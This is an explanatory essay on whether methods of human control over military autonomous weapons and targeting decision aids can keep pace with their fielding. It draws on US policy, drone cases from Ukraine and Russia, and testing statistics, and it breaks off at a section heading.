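# Whether research on human control can keep pace with military autonomous systems

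## What it means to control an autonomous weapon or a decision aid

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A decision aid is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action for a person who formally decides. Armed forces use both for work that soldiers and staff officers used to do. Human control over these systems means that people can still foresee what a system will do, limit it, supervise it, stop it and account for it afterwards. Engineers, testers and psychologists have to develop methods for securing that control, and it is an open question whether they can do so as fast as the systems are developed.

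### Seven functions in one attack

An attack involves seven functions: finding an object, identifying it, tracking it, choosing it over other candidates, approving the attack, striking, and assessing the result. A person can perform all seven, and software can take over any of them. Delegation, the transfer of a function from a person to a machine, therefore happens function by function.

This section uses two invented systems as examples, a drone and a decision aid. The drone is a small explosive aircraft that a crew of two launches into a five-by-five-kilometre area, where it hunts air-defence vehicles for up to forty minutes. The decision aid runs on computers at a brigade headquarters. It combines satellite images, drone video and intercepted radio traffic, and every hour it produces a ranked list of suspected artillery positions for an officer to accept or reject.

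| Function | The drone | The decision aid |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Software scans the box through a camera | Software scans images, video and radio traffic |
| Identify | Software compares shapes with stored examples | Software labels each object and attaches a score |
| Track | Software | Software, while a sensor covers the spot |
| Choose | Software picks one vehicle | Software ranks the positions; the officer picks from the list |
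| Approve | The crew, once, before launch | The officer, for each position |
| Strike | Software steers the drone into the vehicle | A gun crew fires |
| Assess | The crew, using a second drone | Software compares images; the officer confirms |

People give approval in both cases, but they approve different things. The drone's crew approve a type of vehicle, an area and a time period before anyone knows whether such a vehicle is there. The officer approves one position at a time from a list drawn up by software, and may never see a position that the software missed or ranked fortieth.

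*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision aids to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees; developers now increasingly train them on data. The paper places them in the observe-orient-decide-act loop, US colonel John Boyd's model of decision-making. Aids sift raw intelligence and assemble a picture of the situation (observing and orienting), then generate and rank options for the person who decides. The paper distinguishes aids that process intelligence from those that nominate targets, which come later in the loop because they help choose what to attack. One of its examples of intelligence processing is MetaConstellation, a platform from the American firm Palantir that combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media. Palantir claims that it can alert users when conditions they have set are met.

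### Where selecting a target begins

The most widely cited definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritise the selected ones, time the shot and steer the final approach.

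The classification therefore depends almost entirely on whether a person or the weapon chooses the specific target. The directive treats a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a model of tank. The invented drone is autonomous by this test because its crew approved only a type of vehicle. If the crew had picked out one vehicle on a video feed and let the drone home in on it, the same aircraft with the same software could have counted as semi-autonomous, so examining the drone itself would reveal little about its classification.

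The directive is the main American policy on autonomy in weapons, but on a plain reading it does not cover the hypothetical decision aid, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems (along with mines, cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms). Yet the list the aid gives the officer may determine which position the guns shell. The Pentagon's general ethical principles for AI do apply to the aid.

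A person is "in the loop" if they must approve each action, and "on the loop" if they watch the system and can intervene. The officer with the decision aid is in the loop. The drone's crew are on the loop while they have a live video link and an abort button, but they are neither in nor on the loop once the drone flies out of radio range.

Policy on which of these positions people should occupy is still unsettled. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting, the new text describes a future change from systems "in which a human initiates actions" to systems where AI initiates them and people monitor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not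 autonomously select or strike targets. Both accounts can be true, because the official described present practice and the disputed passage comes from a chapter about the future.

### Judgment, control or command

The US standard for human involvement requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon adopted the phrase in a 2012 directive and kept it in the 2023 update. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, called it a centrepiece of the US position at the United Nations. Neither version of the directive defines "appropriate". The Arms Control Association remarked on the omission, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new directive a missed opportunity to clear up the old one's ambiguities.

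The Department of Defense adds firmer requirements to the phrase. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, and if it cannot, it must break off or obtain further input from the operator. Its interface must display its status and give trained operators a clear way to switch functions on and off. The standard does not specify when the judgement has to happen. A commander who studies the terrain, the enemy and the test record, and then releases forty drones for the night, has exercised human judgement over the use of force, even if nobody has looked at any individual target.

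Many critics of autonomous weapons prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 it had become central to the UN's discussions of autonomous weapons. It still has no agreed definition, and the United States objects that it is subjective and ambiguous, though the US government's own phrase, "appropriate levels", is also vague.

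The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to give the phrase a foundation in 2018. Their account, as Liu and Xu explain it, starts from moral responsibility and sets two conditions. The process that leads to an action must respond to reasons for and against the action, and that process must be the person's own. Suppose a bus full of civilians stops beside the air-defence vehicle. A pilot would see a reason to hold off. If the drone's software cannot register the bus and the crew have no link to the drone, the first condition fails, however carefully the crew drew the box.

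A more practical version appears in work by Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, who take from earlier reviews four elements that definitions of meaningful human control tend to share:

- operators have the training and the information to make informed decisions about the weapon;
- they have a means to intervene, and enough time to understand the situation and use it;
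- good design and extensive testing make the weapon predictable and reliable;
- a framework of accountability covers the weapon from design to retirement.

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) argues that the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" has done harm. Some people take it to require a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer exercises such control by coding part of the targeting software. He also finds the word too passive, because a user can have an abort button without any duty to think about pressing it. He proposes "mindful human control" instead, which requires the user to be present, conscious and undistracted. An interface could help by blocking an attack until the user has checked other sources for civilians near the target.

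His criticism is more persuasive than his proposed remedy. A log can record whether an operator opened a second source and how long they spent on it, but an operator can click through a compulsory check without paying attention. Investigators could ask, as Holland Michel suggests, whether the user was attentive or trusted the machine uncritically, but they would be asking after the strike.

Hepworth and colleagues, by contrast, object that "meaningful human control" demands too much. They argue that an enemy will disrupt the radio links on which continuous supervision depends, and that direct control sacrifices the speed that armed forces want from autonomy. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, modelled on mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk and leaves the method to subordinates, which in this case may include machines.

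In a fictional example from Hepworth and colleagues, a robotic ground vehicle carries a wounded soldier to a field hospital, with orders to notify the commander of any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7%. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it partway along. That is sensible for an ambulance, but an armed drone that exceeded its limits in the same way could break the Pentagon's existing rule, under which a weapon that cannot finish within its limits must break off or get further input from the operator. Hepworth and colleagues accept that guardrails for such a machine are a challenge for both engineers and those who govern its use, and that someone has to verify that it operates under the same norms as a human subordinate. In practice, a commander who can intervene less must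 rely more on what testers established in the months before launch.

Official language is also changing. UN negotiators now speak of "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the two countries' delegations got mandatory human checks on AI-selected targets removed from the draft rules. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the 2023 directive within 90 days. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the directive rather than replacing it, but concedes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Software like the invented decision aid is a hard case for any drafter because it can nominate a target but carries no warhead.

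### Control before, during and after use

A more useful question for a tester is when control takes place. Before use, people control a system through its design, its conditions of use, and testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). TEVV checks that the system meets its specification and suits its use. The conditions of use are the places, times, targets, weather and enemy countermeasures for which the system is approved. For the invented drone, they might be daylight, open country and no known decoys. The Pentagon ties its approvals to such conditions, and a substantial change in a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures can require a new senior review.

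During use, control consists of supervision, automatic limits and the ability to abort. These fail in different circumstances. The drone's crew can supervise it only while the radio link holds. A software limit that forbids attacks outside the box works without the link, but it requires accurate data on the drone's location. With the decision aid, control depends mostly on the officer's power to reject a position, which provides little control if the officer has ten seconds for each one.

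Audit and investigation come after use. If the drone hits a tractor, investigators need the sensor recordings, the software version and a record of what the crew saw to tell a misidentification from a badly drawn box. Their findings can lead to changes in the next design, the training or the conditions of use.

This last stage is easy to neglect. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, one from each, by the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress. Although these officials were building the systems, three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

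### Control research and control lag

Control research develops and validates methods of human control: testing, mathematical proof, automatic limits, interfaces, training and audit. For example, researchers might establish how many dummy vehicles a drone must be tested against, in what weather and among which decoys, to justify trusting it in battle. A range crew that flies the drone at fifty dummy vehicles is applying a method routinely, which does not count as control research.

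The US Department of Defense divides the responsibility among several offices. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the development of new verification and testing methods and the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees standards for realistic trials, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance on testing AI. The armed services run their own tests and train the operators. Outside government, the work draws on several disciplines. Hepworth and colleagues come from two Australian universities and the research institute RAND Australia, and Xu works in a psychology department.

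Control research keeps pace if a validated method of controlling a function already exists when an armed force delegates that function. If it does not, there is a control lag: the time between the use of the delegated function in the field and the validation of a method for controlling it. For a function *f* under conditions of use *c*,

*lag(f, c)* = date of validation − date of first use in the field,

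and the lag is zero if validation comes first. Say that an army fields the invented drone in January 2027. Researchers validated a method for checking its tracking in 2025, and they validate one for checking its identification of vehicles in July 2028. The lag is zero for tracking and eighteen months for identifying. The drone may perform perfectly throughout those eighteen months. The trouble is that nobody has good grounds for saying so in advance.

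There are three ways to shorten the lag. Faster research brings validation forward but requires more money, skilled people and test ranges. Later fielding delays first use, but soldiers meanwhile fight without a weapon that might have protected them. Narrower use changes *c*. The army fields the drone on time, but only over terrain such as desert, where existing methods already cover it. This makes the drone less useful and relies on commanders to respect the restriction when a battle is going badly. For the decision aid, narrower use could mean that software finds and identifies gun positions while analysts continue to rank them.

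An army can also appear to shorten the lag by accepting weaker evidence as validation. The standard in the Pentagon's directive is "sufficient confidence", and it defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Some tolerance is unavoidable, because any weapon that fires can hit the wrong target. But unless someone sets the acceptable level before the tests begin, officials can declare the lag over whenever they need the weapon. Gallego (2026), a US senator writing to the defence secretary about the coming revision, asked what would offset the risks of any change that shortens testing.

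Validation that has caught up with a system can also fall behind again. If a software update changes the drone, or the enemy starts placing plywood decoys in the fields, the earlier validation no longer covers the conditions in which the drone is flying. The directive therefore requires the services to watch for changes in design or surroundings that call for further testing.

Researchers have to judge each function separately because the methods differ so much. Testers can measure tracking error in metres against a vehicle whose position they know. Choosing a target requires judging whether a particular vehicle is worth attacking at that place and time, given who is standing near it, and no instrument supplies the right answer. Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one type of military AI often does not transfer to another. Favourable evidence often does not transfer either, so a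 long record with homing missiles does not validate software that nominates targets. An average across the functions would be misleading, because an error in one function affects those that follow. If a drone has misidentified a tractor as a target, for example, excellent tracking makes it more likely to hit the tractor.

However, assessing each function separately is not enough to assess the whole system. An officer may reliably catch bad nominations in a trial that contains many of them, then stop looking closely once better software makes them rare. The improvement in ranking would then have made ineffective an approval method that researchers had validated.

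## How functions pass from operators to machines

Armed forces usually automate an attack one function at a time. They choose the function that is failing or ties up the most people, then use the result in the field until another function becomes the weak point. In the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, the weak point has usually been the radio link. In a headquarters, it is more often that there are too few analysts to review everything the sensors collect.

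### From the radio link to the choice of target

Ukraine turned to small commercial drones because they were cheap. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* puts their price at a few hundred dollars each, compared with tens of millions for an American Predator or Reaper. A pilot watches live video from the drone's camera and performs nearly every function of the attack, from finding and identifying a vehicle to choosing it as the target and steering the drone into it. The pilot relies on two radio signals, the video coming back and the commands going out, and a jammer drowns out both with noise. Armies tend to place jammers near whatever they want to protect, so a pilot often loses the picture in the last seconds of flight, when steering matters most.

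Engineers on both sides automated those last seconds early. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the picture is still good. The software then looks for the same object in each new video frame and steers the drone towards it, with or without a radio link. In the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) calls this stage the "last mile". The pilot still identifies and chooses the target, so the Pentagon's directive would class such a weapon as semi-autonomous. According to the Russian exile outlet Meduza (2026), this was the only large-scale use of machine vision in attack drones as of August 2026.

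Russia's Lancet, a drone that circles until its operator finds a target, has a similar feature. One operator said in an interview that he can switch on an aid called "Ira" for the final approach. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, links the name to IRRA, software that the Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, sells for civilian work such as monitoring energy sites and spotting fires. Outsiders can easily overestimate such a weapon's autonomy. ZALA has reported Lancet strikes on fast Ukrainian sea drones, but Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the manoeuvres in the footage looked like those of a human pilot.

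Jamming also disrupts satellite positioning, so developers automated navigation too. The drone compares its camera images with stored images of the ground. One drone described in IEEE Spectrum can correct its position when it recognises a crossroads, then either turn for home or fly on through the jamming until the satellite signal returns. Automated navigation lets a crew send a drone much further than they can see, but no pilot is watching when it arrives, so nobody can mark the target.

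Recognition software addresses that difficulty. Developers train it on thousands of images until it can label a shape as a truck, a river or a person. While the link holds, the software can point out possible targets for the pilot to accept or reject. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* lists recognition, tracking and navigation among the functions that AI has improved in systems Ukraine uses, but adds that these systems typically did not carry out the whole process of finding, selecting and engaging a target on their own. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* similarly reports that the systems he had examined by March could navigate, keep going under jamming and complete a strike, but that a person had to choose the target.

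Delegating the choice of target takes little extra engineering. A drone that can recognise vehicles, follow one and steer into it already has the camera, the computer and most of the software. It still needs a rule for picking among the objects it recognises, and its users have to let it act on that rule without their approval. The step is much larger for research on human control. A pilot who marks a target has looked at that object and its surroundings. If the pilot no longer marks targets, testers have to show in advance that the software will choose acceptably when it encounters objects and bystanders that nobody has yet seen.

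Armies can avoid jamming without taking this last step, since some pilots steer through a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone, which a radio jammer cannot affect. But Kramer reports that pilots have become prime targets, and a drone that needs no pilot removes that danger. The onboard computer is also affordable. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* gives a starting price of $249 for the Jetson Orin, a small computer module made by the American chip company Nvidia. That could nearly double the price of the cheapest drones, but it is small compared with the cost of training and protecting a pilot.

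Air defence has also become more automated because the attackers come in large numbers. *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds* (Zavadska, June 2026) describes an interceptor system that automates 95% of the work of bringing down a Shahed, a long-range attack drone, and reports that Ukraine had tested it successfully in combat. The percentage reveals little about human control, because the remaining 5% could be the decision to attack or only the launch. It is also far easier to approve automatic attacks on an uncrewed Shahed than on a vehicle on a road, which may have civilians in or beside it.

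Both countries have ways to improve the recognition software with footage from the war. According to a post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), more than 100 companies can use real combat video through a Ukrainian data platform to train software that hunts enemy drones. The Russian company Kronshtadt offers Mushtra-E, a system that automates collecting and checking images, retraining the software and sending it back to the aircraft. CSIS describes versions for permanent airbases and for units in the field. Such a cycle could keep recognition working when the enemy changes its camouflage, but each update could also put earlier test results out of date.

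### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist published a claim that Ukrainian drones had already killed people without a human decision. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes the claimed attack as a test of drones set to destroy anything in a given area. According to Tom's Hardware, Kokhanovskyy said ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in 2024 and searched for targets in what he called "Terminator mode", sending back no video and accepting no commands. He said piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

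Nobody outside the test has confirmed this. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not done so and probably never will. The later inspection, if it took place, shows only that something hit two soldiers and a truck, which in a heavily contested sector could have been artillery or another drone. It cannot show what the software recognised before it attacked. The count also doesn't give a hit rate, because it doesn't show how many of the ten drones found anything.

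Kokhanovskyy also has a stake in autonomous weapons. He wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomous targeting and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that needs people only at the last step, according to a June item in Small Wars Journal (2026). His account may still be true. Admitting that his drones attacked anything they saw is a poor way to promote them, and the account fits what engineers could already do in 2024. dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, also mentions reports from 2023 of Ukrainian drones that found and attacked vehicles without help.

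If the account is right, the drones had almost no ability to tell lawful targets from protected people, so there was little discrimination to test. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said of the mode. People controlled the attack only by choosing the area and the moment, so the safety of medics and stray civilians depended on the crew knowing whether any were there. Without a link, the drones also left little of the evidence an investigator would want. According to Small Wars Journal, such an attack may leave no operator logs or video, which makes a violation harder to establish and easier to deny.

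AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that the company has not repeated the experiment, but accounts differ on why. Kokhanovskyy blames government restrictions, according to dev.ua. One academic told New Scientist that the attack must have shown that keeping people in the loop is militarily more effective. No public test data supports either explanation.

The scope of the Ukrainian restriction is unclear. Small Wars Journal describes a ban on AI in the final stage of an interception, which, read literally, would outlaw the lock-on guidance that both armies use. Tom's Hardware and dev.ua describe a narrower ban on autonomous final targeting of people. The narrower version fits better with the account of Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, who told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores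 and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke indicated that the government was talking with defence companies about relaxing the restriction.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

The second case has physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a small fixed-wing drone, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told the New York Times that operators had programmed it to fly to the station, where its software would pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

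| Claim | Basis | How far outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Molniya drones used in the city carried Jetson Orin computers | Wreckage from this and other attacks | Reporters photographed the computers in two drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia identified them |
| The drones had cameras but no antennas | Ukrainian examination of wreckage | Reporters saw those two drones; Meduza notes that the published pictures do not show the one that killed the three |
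| About six drones flew together without sending radio signals | Ukrainian air-defence officials | The claim depends on the officials' word |
| The software had learned to recognise propane tanks | Unencrypted code that officials said they had examined | The claim depends on the officials' word |
| The drone was going to choose a tank by itself | Inference from the code, the computer and the missing antenna | The drone crashed before it reached the tanks |

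No single item proves that the drone could choose a target. A drone without an antenna can fly to preset coordinates, and Kramer lists such drones among the earlier models. The computer held images of the terrain, so it could have been there only for navigation. The code is the strongest evidence because it reportedly names the kinds of object the drone was to attack. Together, the items make a good case that Russia was trying out software that finds its own aim point. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, called the Nvidia module "the best proof" of such experiments.

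The deaths are weaker evidence of what happens when software chooses targets. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to avoid a building near the petrol station. Tom's Hardware reports that it hit the wall of an apartment block and exploded near people sheltering below. The software therefore failed at steering, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall. People had also picked a civilian petrol station as the destination, so perfect target recognition would have sent the drone into the propane tanks.

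This drone may not have been an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. The operators selected the petrol station and the software selected which tank to hit, so the drone was autonomous only if each tank counts as a separate target. Even then, the directive's category of a specific group of targets could cover the tanks at one named station, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. For control, it matters more what the drone would have done if it had drifted to another station with similar tanks, and the published evidence does not settle that.

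Zaporizhzhia has already adapted, with about 240 miles of anti-drone netting and plastic sheets propped at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware. Any test that the drone's developers ran against ordinary tanks would now be a less reliable guide to its behaviour in the city. A drone that fails to recognise its target may miss altogether or select something else that looks similar.

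### From labelling images to proposing attacks

Headquarters began by delegating image analysis to software. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 so that software could label objects in drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, combines such detections with other intelligence on one screen, where staff can also nominate targets. The software, which at first helped find and identify targets, now also helps choose them.

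Functions can pass from operators to machines even without jamming, because speeding up one function lengthens the queue for the next. Suppose the hypothetical decision aid from the previous section begins to list 400 suspected artillery positions an hour instead of 40, and the officer needs a minute to check each one. The officer can review only 60 an hour, so the brigade has a reason to let software rank the list. Once the ranking seems reliable, checking becomes the slow part, and commanders have a reason to shorten it or reserve full checks for the positions judged to need them.

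Automating the earlier functions can save a great deal of labour. CSIS estimates that AI replaces 99% of the human labour involved in extracting intelligence from sound and text in Ukraine. This figure does not measure how often the software gets a word wrong or misses a message. The US command that ran the 2026 campaign against Iran claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* attributes part of that speed to AI-assisted systems.

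Language models extend delegation from analysing images to written staff work, such as summarising reports, comparing sources and drafting recommendations. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon has tools from the AI company Anthropic on its classified networks and has used them in operations against Iran. On the day of that report, the department announced AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described them as a network of AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, and promised to keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision".

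In April 2026 General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained that Pentagon staff did not use language models every day the way other people did, and said that the armed forces had to "become early adopters". Defense One's *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare* (2026) also reports his view that autonomous weapons would be an essential part of everything the forces do.

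Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on using its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the White House ordered federal agencies to phase out its tools. In late March a federal judge temporarily blocked both measures. A supplier can try to limit delegation by contract, but only for its own product, and the customer can look for another supplier.

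### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

This sequence might lead to the arrangement anticipated in the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine, in which AI initiates actions while people monitor. With the hypothetical decision aid, software would start preparing an attack and the officer would have to notice a reason to stop it. A bad nomination that a busy or distracted officer overlooks may then lead to an attack, which it could not do when a person had to initiate each one.

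The argument for the change is speed. NDTV quotes the doctrine as saying that faster warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. It also predicts better accuracy, since software could compare data from several sensors to confirm a report. Some targeting experts also favor more automation, and suggest that software could check a proposed target against public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. Software would then do a check that staff may not have time for, without changing who makes the decision.

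The same document also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight." It says that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting says that automation does not replace human thinking. The doctrine holds commanders responsible for the effects of their attacks and for compliance with the law of war, whatever tool they used.

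A Joint Staff spokesperson called the revisions significant and said they drew on exercises, wargames and a multi-year review. The Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions depends on which decisions count as critical. An army that automates its functions one by one can also gradually reclassify decisions as no longer critical.

### How Russia and the United States scale up

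Russia tends to fight with a new system first and organise its production afterwards. CSIS describes the Molniya drone as a typical case, in which civilian engineers and volunteers experimented in workshops and the state paid for standard designs and mass production once the drone had proved effective at the front. The company Kronshtadt did the opposite, starting with state contracts and ambitious plans for swarms under a command aircraft. CSIS found no verifiable evidence that anyone had fielded those swarms, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

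The V2U, another Russian attack drone, has probably taken over the most functions from its operators. CSIS judges that it is likely fully autonomous, because Ukrainian specialists found no components for operator control and saw the drones select targets independently. Groups of V2Us appear to coordinate by visual markings instead of radio. Tom's Hardware dates the drone's combat use to February 2025, and the first AI-guided Molniya flights to May 2026. Russia thus took about fifteen months to extend autonomous target selection from a specialised drone to trials on a mass-produced one. According to CSIS, Russia kept developing the V2U in combat despite civilian casualties.

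Official Russian targets are larger still, though they cover all unmanned aviation and do not count autonomous weapons separately. A draft strategy sets them at about 130,000 aircraft a year by 2030 and 350,000 by 2035. The government is drafting an AI law that could take effect in September 2027, and CSIS reports that the draft exempts defence and security uses. Hardware remains a weakness, because American firms made 57% of the processors among the AI-related components that investigators recovered from Russian unmanned systems. But small modules such as the Jetson Orin reach Russia through resellers, and Tom's Hardware notes that US export controls on data-centre chips do not cover these modules.

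The United States is building the organisation first. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. He named it after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army, and compared the longbow to cheap drones. Owen West, on leave as head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, runs the project with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who has led the development of unmanned systems.

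Their timetable is tight. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a one-page memo of 30 November with these dates:

- by 4 December 2026, guidance to the armed forces and instructions to the services on careers in robotics;
- by 31 December, talks with Congress about the command's powers to buy equipment and to act somewhat like a service;
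- by 7 January 2027, the choice of a first commander for the president to nominate;
- by 1 October 2027, initial operational capability, the point at which the command can begin limited work.

According to the memo, the command's mission is building affordable unmanned forces quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on defence than the attack costs. The passage Vincent quotes lists speed and cost as goals and does not mention human control. This omission proves little about the eventual rules, since the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would still apply. However, the published plan sets dates only for people, powers and equipment.

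Funding and legal authority are less settled than the dates. According to National Law Review, a legal news site, most procurement funds will probably stay with the army, navy and air force, while the project office recommends how to shift them and tests a faster way of buying. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. National Law Review argues that the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but that the Senate must confirm the commander, and that the special budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own budget line and authority over operational tests. According to the November memo, the defence secretary can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act.

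*Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up a component of the new command. The day after Hegseth's announcement, the Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the Army to create its own command for autonomous systems. He also ordered faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles, resupply boats, reconnaissance systems and "autonomous fires", meaning artillery and missiles, by fiscal year 2028. That fiscal year begins on 1 October 2027, the day the joint command is due to start limited work, so the first of these systems could reach soldiers while the joint headquarters is still hiring staff.

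## Why testing takes longer than development

The US Army's order to field autonomous vehicles and artillery by fiscal year 2028 leaves about a year to find out how often they go wrong. In that time, developers can retrain recognition software on recent combat footage and quickly see whether it finds more tanks. Testers have to find out how often the software mistakes something else for a tank, and if that happens rarely, they have to watch for a long time to see it even once.

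### How many trials a claim needs

To test the hypothetical drone that hunts air-defence vehicles, testers set out dummy air-defence vehicles, trucks and tractors on a range, launch the drone and record what it attacks. Each flight is one trial, and an attack on anything other than an air-defence vehicle is a failure. If *p* is the failure rate that the army wants to rule out, a drone that fails at exactly that rate has a probability of 1 − *p* of completing one flight without a failure, and (1 − *p*)ⁿ of completing *n* independent flights without one.

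The testers keep flying until a drone that bad would be very unlikely to have a clean record. By convention, "very unlikely" means a chance of 5% or less:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the testers need about 3/*p* flights. If none of them fails, the testers can claim 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*. This means that a drone with a failure rate of *p* or worse would complete that many flights without a failure at most one time in twenty, not that the drone has a 95% chance of being good enough.

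Suppose the army wants a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. To show this with 95% confidence, testers need 2,995 flights without a failure, which takes 150 weeks at 20 flights a week.

| Flights without a failure | Time at 20 a week | Claim supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 weeks | failure rate below 3.7% |
| 1,040 | 1 year | below 0.29% |
| 2,995 | 150 weeks | below 0.1% |
| 29,956 | nearly 29 years | below 0.01% |

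These are the best cases, because a single failure raises the number of flights needed from 2,995 to about 4,740. Even a drone that fails on average once in 2,000 flights, half as often as the army allows, has only about a 22% chance of completing 2,995 flights without a failure.

Now suppose the developers change the software every four weeks. Each version gets 80 flights, and a clean record supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 3.7%. If the army then launches 1,000 drones, the tests have not ruled out 36 wrong attacks, when the army wanted no more than one. Makers of driverless cars have the same problem on a larger scale. *Certified Control* (2021) cites an estimate that cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill fewer people than human drivers, who cause about one death per 100 million miles. The driverless-car company Waymo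 claimed to have driven about 20 million miles at the time. The paper adds that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence.

A rich army could afford to finish testing the simplest case, one version of one drone in one set of conditions, before the next update. Testers would need to make about 750 flights a week to complete all 2,995, but a drone without a warhead can land and fly again.

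The army will want to use the drone in more than one set of conditions. Three kinds of terrain, by day and by night, in summer and in winter, make twelve combinations. Supporting a separate claim for each, at 2,995 flights per combination, would require 35,940 flights, or more than 34 years at 20 a week. The testers could instead spread 2,995 flights evenly over the twelve and make one claim about the average. Each combination would then get about 250 flights, enough to support only a claim that its failure rate is below 1.2%. A drone that failed on average once in every 200 flights over villages on winter nights, and never in other conditions, would have more than a one-in-four chance of completing all the tests without a failure. A commander who planned to use it in those conditions would learn little from the average.

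### The limits for aircraft and power stations

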